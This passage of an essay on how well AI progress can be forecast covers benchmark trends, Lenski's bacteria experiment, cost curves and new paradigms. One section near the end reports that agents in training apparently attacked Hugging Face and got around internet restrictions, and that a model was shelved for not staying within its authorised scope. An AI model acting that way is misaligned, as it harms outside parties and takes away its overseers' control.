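A forecast's starting point can also be wrong, as it was for revenue. AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published its trial, in which experienced developers took longer to complete their work when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the group's estimate of the speed-up was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

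Loose wording leaves some forecasts without a clear result. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April. Cotra gave a 20% chance that an AI system would write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or computer-science journal "from scratch" during 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers told her that the agents probably couldn't explain the work well enough to write the papers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she calls the result ambiguous but says the forecast was beaten in spirit.

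Two very different "time horizon" forecasts could both be right because they cover different kinds of tasks. Cotra's guess of over 100 hours was for tasks like METR's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that need little new thinking and are easy to check.

### Extrapolation against judgement

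In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation. These results include questions about bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Questions about recent AI benchmarks fit neither description.

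Erdil argues that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from a task's difficulty works better for tasks it can't yet do. The results in this section fit the first half of that claim fairly well. In the cases of Cybench and Todd's low scores, forecasters lost accuracy when they ignored a trend or read it on the wrong scale. MATH in 2021 shows the limit of extrapolation, since a few scores near 7% hardly made a trend.

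The second half has much less of a track record. Erdil estimates that developers might need any amount of compute up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find a learning method that matches the one evolution gave the human brain. He estimates that at least 15 factors of ten remain beyond the compute already used. If each factor is equally likely to bring success, and compute use grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute. Nobody can check such a forecast against the outcome yet, and his best-known example of the approach, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, isn't due either.

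Forecasters have sometimes used judgement to improve on a model or trend, correcting it for a stated reason. When the AI Futures Project's 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate, though the milestone has not arrived. Cotra's January 2026 adjustment to the long-run trend was also in the right direction, but too small.

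### How much a few outcomes can show

The experts gave each of the tournament's four AI outcomes a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. These outcomes favor the experts, but less strongly than they seem to, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Starting from even odds, the odds that the experts had the more accurate view are only about 3 to 1 if the outcomes amount to a single surprise. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1.

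A standard formula gives the cases in between. If n results have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With four results and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for these questions, but adding more benchmarks from the same years clearly adds less evidence than their number suggests.

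Cotra's own record shows that one year of results settles little. She came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, with benchmark forecasts that were mostly too high, but the next year her software forecast soon looked too low. Lowering her 2026 figures to correct for her 2025 error would have made them worse. She also made ten predictions about specific tasks for 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so she should expect five to come true by December. By mid-August three or four had done so, depending on how the mathematics paper is judged. A steady pace would have produced about three by then, so the count is only weak support for her impression that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

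A simple hit rate is even harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely each prediction was to come true at the time, since a forecaster who predicts only near-certain events can score close to 100%.

Short-run accuracy is also little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI gives one reason, using Lifland and Erdil as its example. Erdil has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, but he and Lifland mainly disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards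 such machines, which another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle.

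## How far forecasts carry over to systems that people design

Almost all the AI forecasts with known results concern language models that developers built in much the same way. These forecasts can't show whether the field would have reached the same abilities by a different route, and nobody can rerun its history. Evolutionary biologists have long disagreed about the same question for living things, and some have found ways to test it.

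### Convergence and contingency

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the "tape of life" from an early point, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. An outcome is contingent if it depends on earlier events that might not have happened. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton give examples in *Convergent minds*, such as the survival of Pikaia, an early ancestor of the vertebrates, and the meteor that killed the large dinosaurs and left room for mammals.

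Other biologists point to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same feature. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes, although their ancestors looked very different. *Evolution*, a paper whose subtitle calls evolution predictable, adds that bacteria and archaea, two distantly related groups of microbes, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Blount (2017), in *Replaying Evolution*, quotes the view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

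We can reconcile the two ideas by asking what a feature depends on. Trees have evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which have tissue that carries water up from the ground. Vascular plants evolved once, more than 400 million years ago. Trees were therefore likely to evolve given vascular plants, but we can't say they were likely given plant life in general. The shark's shape likewise depends on a backbone, and squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water with very different bodies.

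Suppose vascular tissue had a 10% chance of evolving, and trees had a 95% chance of evolving once it existed. The overall chance of trees would be 9.5%, but counting the separate origins of trees would only help estimate the 95%. The single origin of vascular plants is also weak evidence that they were unlikely, because the first ones may have spread fast enough to prevent a second origin.

Whether two outcomes count as the same depends on how we describe them. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, one with a beak and the other with a long finger. A forecast of "an animal that digs grubs out of dead wood" would have been right about both, but a forecast of a beak would have been right only about woodpeckers. Capability milestones resemble the first forecast because they specify what a system does, not how it works. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*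 (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviewed experiments and natural cases and concluded that closely related lineages often evolve in the same way, while different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge.

### What present AI abilities depend on

Nearly all the leading language models use the transformer architecture and learn to predict human writing. When models from several companies acquire the same skill, the reason may be their common design and training rather than independent development. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, cites a companion study in which the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.77.

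*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay, predicts that learning systems will form the same concepts when they share data and face similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they observe. It also describes a hidden dependence on architecture. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to look at each image at several resolutions at once. The changes that altered these classifiers' labels also made sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant to turn it into a dinosaur. So two systems can agree on ordinary tests and still have learned different things.

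For language models, the most important precondition seems to be a vast supply of human writing, including worked solutions to problems. Changing the training text changes what a model can do at a given loss, but replacing the transformer with Mamba made little difference. Mamba is only a partly independent test, though, because it was trained on the same text with similar methods.

Reasoning models also depend on reinforcement learning, which rewards success and so needs a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems. We can be fairly confident that another company with enough compute and web text would have built models with similar abilities, but there is very little evidence about what researchers would have achieved without that text.

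### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best replay experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations as they grow back. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations so researchers can revive them. To measure fitness, they mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's.

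In 2013 Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the average fitness over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give both, with w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431}, \qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

The left-hand curve is a hyperbola, on which fitness never exceeds 1.70. The other is a power law with no limit, on which fitness eventually rises by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. The team tested both curves with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations.

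| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Both together | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the middle row is a true forecast, because both curves were fitted to data that ended at 50,000 generations. In that row the bacteria gained about one and a half times as much fitness as the power law predicted, though with nine populations the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). As with loss, the error looks much smaller as a share of the total, at about 1% of fitness.

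In backtests, the researchers fitted both curves to an early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations. The power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbola always predicted too little improvement. With language models, the usual danger is predicting too much improvement, which happens when a loss law has no floor. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a general rule for whether to include a limit.

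The populations also differed from one another in lasting ways that the averages don't show. The standard deviation between populations was about 5%, as large as the average gain over 20,000 generations. One population had the lowest fitness at every measurement and the smallest gain, although a population that is behind should have more room to improve. Lenski and colleagues infer that it had evolved a genome that fewer mutations could improve.

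A much larger difference appeared in another population. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one population had evolved the ability to use it. This happened at about generation 31,500, by which time billions of mutations had occurred in every population, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*). In 2018, still only one of the twelve populations had the ability, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* by Leon, D'Alton and colleagues.

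Researchers restarted the population from frozen samples and found that the ability to feed on citrate depended on earlier mutations. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* summarises the explanation. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A mutation switched it on. This would have harmed the ancestor, but this population had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product of neighbouring cells, which made access to citrate slightly useful. Highly beneficial mutations had also become rare by then, so fitter rivals didn't immediately displace the first weak citrate users. By generation 33,000, their descendants were better at using citrate, and the population had grown several-fold.

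### How far the bacteria resemble language models

Loss is an average over many predictions, and fitness depends on many mutations, so small contributions add up to a smooth curve in both. A single ability, however, can depend on a rare precondition. One success in twelve populations is weak evidence of how rare that precondition is, since the 95% interval for each population's chance of success runs from 0.2% to 38%. Researchers who train only a few models with different random seeds have the same difficulty estimating how likely an ability is to appear.

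Blount, Lenski and Losos found that evolution is most repeatable in overall fitness, less so in individual traits, and least in genes. Populations that are equally fit in their usual medium also tend to differ more in fitness when moved to a new one. Similarly, models with equal loss can transfer differently to new tasks.

The smooth fitness curve also leaves out the most important exception, the citrate population, which Lenski and colleagues excluded because the usual test no longer gave a valid measure of its fitness. Forecasters have a similar problem when a model becomes too capable for a benchmark to measure or cheats on it, because the trend is then based only on the systems that the old test can still measure.

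The experiment supports only the most modest claim about paths, because its populations shared an ancestor and an environment. They correspond to runs of one recipe with different seeds, not to the products of rival companies. The horizontal axis also differs from that of a scaling ladder, where each point is a separate model trained from scratch. Each bacterial population continues from where it was the day before, so its fitness curve is more like the progress of one long training run.

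Similar curves can have different causes. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in Avida, a program in which small pieces of software copy themselves, mutate and compete, and suggested that it may be a general feature of evolving systems. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that it is hard to tell from a slowing fitness curve alone which explanation is right, or even whether mutations affect one another. The power laws in language models are therefore no reason to expect AI to share the other properties of evolving bacteria.

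### What changes when people choose the target

Nobody was trying to produce citrate users in Lenski's laboratory. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question what the long wait implies about contingency. They cite earlier work by their own group, in which van Hofwegen and colleagues selected directly for growth on citrate. That work produced dozens of citrate-using strains, the fastest within about a dozen generations, so the ability was rare mainly under conditions that hardly favoured it.

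AI developers routinely select for specific skills. When they decide to improve a skill, they collect examples, build practice tasks and reward success. A forecast based on the trend from before anyone worked on that skill will then predict progress that is too slow. Forecasters are likely to predict progress that is too fast if they apply a trend from programming or mathematics to a neglected skill. Knowing what companies are paying people to work on helps with both forecasts.

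Companies also copy one another, which bacteria in separate flasks can't do. Suppose twelve developers each have a one-in-twelve chance of finding a needed method in a given year. A forecast about one named developer should give it 8%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{12} \approx 65\%$$

and the others may have the method soon afterwards. The field as a whole is then more predictable than any of its members. A company that gets stuck, like the least fit of Lenski's populations, can abandon its recipe and adopt a rival's. In practice developers often fail for the same reasons, so 65% is too high for twelve real companies with these odds.

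Developers also react to forecasts. Chip makers used Moore's law as a schedule, planning their investments around the expected doubling of components on a chip. Forecasts from scaling ladders also determine which large runs take place, so the forecasts for those runs tend to be too optimistic. Suppose ten recipes are equally good, and the forecasts of their final losses have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a developer picks the recipe with the lowest forecast, its final loss will on average be about 0.015 higher than forecast. Nobody will ever check the other nine forecasts at full scale. Companies also respond to published tests by training on similar material once a score becomes important.

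### Comparing AI development with evolution

Spiro tried to measure what difference design makes by comparing mutations with ablations. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a finished AI system and measure the effect on performance. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In published estimates for organisms ranging from viruses to humans, 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial.

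The distribution of effects had a similar shape in AI and biology. Spiro concludes that the range of possible designs determines this shape, regardless of who or what searches them, and that the larger share of improvements measures the advantage of deliberate search. If so, forecasters could apply some of the statistics of evolution to AI, but the evidence is weak.

Most of the biological data are synthetic, because Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the organisms and generated samples for the rest from published summaries. The best match, with fruit flies, therefore partly reflects the curve that Spiro used to generate the flies' data.

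The AI data are also uneven. Spiro entered 140 ablations by hand, and none of them improved performance. A language model extracted the other 795 from papers, and 15.3% of those were improvements. Spiro thinks the manual selection was too narrow. But if the language model mistook an error rate for a score, it would record a harmful removal as a beneficial one, so someone should check the improvements by hand. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, the manual and extracted data differ by 0.29, which is more than the AI data differ from those of any organism (0.20 or less). These figures may not be exactly comparable, since Spiro rescaled the data for the comparison with organisms.

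Most importantly, an ablation isn't a step in the search for better designs. Researchers publish ablations largely to show that each part of their system is useful, so most removals should make the system worse. When a removal helps, the designers had included something they should have left out, so it isn't good evidence that they searched skilfully. Spiro also accepts that complex modular products such as aircraft or ordinary software might show the same distribution.

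The study also counts 125 named architectures up to 2024 and fits an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of about 142. That would leave room for only 17 more, about as many as appeared in 2017 alone. A close fit to past data doesn't make the ceiling credible, for the same reason that early data can't reveal the ceiling of METR's time horizons.

The evidence on repeated invention is more useful. Spiro lists 14 design features that different groups introduced three to five times, including attention, which lets a model weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Attention still has four origins under a stricter rule that requires different fields and no shared authors. Researchers read one another's work, so Spiro treats these counts as upper limits on independent invention. Whether groups borrowed a method or invented it independently makes little difference if the goal is only to predict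 when the field will have it.

### What cost trends show about forecast error

Long cost records for manufactured goods provide a better test of whether people can forecast designed things. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs had tended to fall exponentially. They modeled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock.

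Two kinds of error then grow with the length of the forecast. Future shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated drift counts again every year. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for shocks correlated from one year to the next. They tested it by making forecasts from earlier dates and comparing them with the actual costs. The errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution once they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast.

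The table applies the simple formula to a hypothetical technology with K = 0.15. A factor of 1.5 means the actual cost will typically be one and a half times the forecast, or two thirds of it.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 10 years of data | Typical error with 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 20 | 3.2 times | 9.3 times |

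Both kinds of error are equally large when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the error from the uncertain drift is larger. The fast trend in AI time horizons began in 2024, so a forecast that extends it to 2030 is well past that point. If progress is a random walk, testing more models from the same few years won't help much, because the accuracy of the drift estimate depends on how many years the record covers.

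These results support the field-wide claim about paths, since Farmer and Lafond did not need to know which companies or inventions would bring costs down. But the results concern the price of existing products. Forecasting a capability milestone often means predicting when a system will do something new, which is closer to predicting when someone will invent a solar panel than when panels will become cheap. Technologies with long cost records are also mostly ones that succeeded.

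### What developers can build and what they release

Developers can also decide not to train or release a system they are able to build. OpenAI did both in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company also paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI was responding to a capability that it expected but had not yet confirmed.

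According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that, after an agent in another training run got around restrictions on internet access in September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

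At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Forecasts of loss, test scores and time horizons don't cover this kind of conduct.

The pauses and the shelved release affect forecasts differently. If time horizons double every 89 days, a two-week pause delays progress by about a sixth of a doubling, far less than the uncertainty in any measured horizon. A shelved release can indefinitely delay a milestone that requires a public product, but it doesn't delay one that only requires a trained system. Forecasters should therefore state whether they are predicting training or release, because a government worried about accidents inside laboratories needs the training date and a company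 that wants to buy the system needs the release date.

Withheld models also distort the public record. If companies hold back their best models for four months, the longest time horizon among public models will be about 40% of the longest in any laboratory, at the same doubling rate. A constant delay doesn't change the slope of the public trend. But if companies become more cautious and the delay grows, public results will make progress look slower than it is.

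### Whether a new paradigm would break the trend

Some leading researchers expect progress from the present approach to stop before it reaches human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers."

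Their best argument concerns how much experience a system needs. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. The software in Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take eight million hours, 160,000 times as long as the author needed. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent years learning how objects move, but that hardly explains the whole difference.

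LeCun wants systems to learn world models, which predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. In his design, called JEPA, the system predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. Meta built a version that let a robot move objects it had never seen before. LeCun believes that human-level intelligence depends on something that language models lack, as the shark's shape depends on a backbone. But *Transformer* reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

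In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander allows that a new paradigm might be necessary but denies that this would put human-level AI far in the future. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, then applies Lindy's law again to estimate the wait for the next advance of equal importance.

Nine years after the transformer, the rule gives a 25% chance of such an advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because there are far more researchers now and AI systems are beginning to help them.

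The rule's accuracy depends on the list of landmarks, which Alexander drew up with hindsight. His list has a gap of 43 years between the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network of 1967, and modern deep learning. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected an even chance of the next advance by 1985, but it came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so the gap doesn't refute it, but a forecaster who relied on the median would have been 25 years too early.

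Alexander also argues that companies have no reason to switch methods while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying ideas that researchers have already proposed, after which progress will continue from the same level and at the same rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and that companies already have the computers for the next method.

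The rapid spread of reasoning models supports his view of how fast adoption happens. It is weaker evidence that the rate of progress stays the same, because progress sped up when those models appeared. Reasoning models were also added to existing language models, but a company that moved to world models might have to replace its training data as well as its design, and there is no store of robot experience comparable to the web.

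Such a change would affect some forecasting methods more than others. JEPA doesn't predict the next token, so developers couldn't compare its loss with a language model's and would have to build new scaling ladders. Trends in task scores and time horizons could continue across the change, because both measure what a system accomplishes.

Forecasts for particular milestones could come true even if LeCun and Sutskever are right about learning. In programming, a computer can generate and check as many practice attempts as a developer will pay for, so a system that learns very inefficiently may still become excellent. Any need for a new paradigm should show first in work where experience is slow or expensive to collect, such as robotics or running a business. Forecasters have few long trends to extend in those areas.
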